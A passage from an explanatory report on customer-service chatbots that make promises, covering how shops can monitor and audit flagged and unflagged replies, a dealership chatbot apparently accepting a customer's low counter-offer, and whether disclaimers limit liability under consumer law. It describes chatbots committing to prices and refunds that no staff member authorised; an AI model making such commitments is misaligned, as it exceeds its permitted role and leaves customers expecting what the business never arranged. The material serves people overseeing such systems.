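A person who reads the flagged conversation can easily spot a false alarm, for example when the promise belongs to a character in a story. Automatic rewriting can hide the error, because the customer may receive a needlessly cautious answer without anyone at the shop seeing the original draft. Staff should therefore regularly compare a sample of drafts with the replies that customers received.

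The log doesn't include promises the detector missed, so staff have to look for them among the unflagged replies. In the illustration, a random sample of 500 unflagged replies from the support bot would contain about 21 missed promises, while a sample of the same size from the general chatbot would almost certainly contain none. The chatbot's operator would learn more by searching later messages for complaints such as "you said you'd remind me". But users complain mainly about broken promises, so the operator can't tell from complaints how many promises the detector missed.

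Canadian Auto Dealer reports that an employee at BMW Toronto spotted the problem with Quinn's offer. Checking the offer against the dealership's own valuation could have stopped it before it went out. AutoSpies puts the customer's counter-offer at $28,500, while other outlets reported $28,000. A log of the conversation would show which price Quinn may have accepted.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

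A shop may be able to avoid some of this work by displaying a notice, since under the objective test a notice can affect what a reasonable customer would believe. Warnings about errors helped OpenAI in *Walters*. A specific notice beside a quoted price, stating that only a written confirmation from staff is an offer, might well prevent a contract. A general notice, such as "Our assistant can make mistakes, and nothing it writes is binding", is much weaker if the chatbot then writes "I'll refund you on Friday" without any sign of doubt.

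A notice on a separate page is weaker still, given the Air Canada ruling. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required businesses to make clear when people are dealing with an AI system (Vonk, 2026, *When your agent promises something that is not true*). But telling customers that they are talking to software doesn't warn them to disregard its promises.

Consumer law may also limit what a disclaimer can do. New Zealand's *Fair Trading Act 1986* generally prohibits contracting out of it, with an exception for parties in trade. A shop therefore can't count on a notice to protect it if its chatbot misleads a consumer about refunds. News Wire reports that the maximum penalty for a business is $600,000 and that a business may face a separate penalty for each breach.

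Even a legally effective notice would leave the customer waiting on Friday for a refund that nobody at the shop had arranged.
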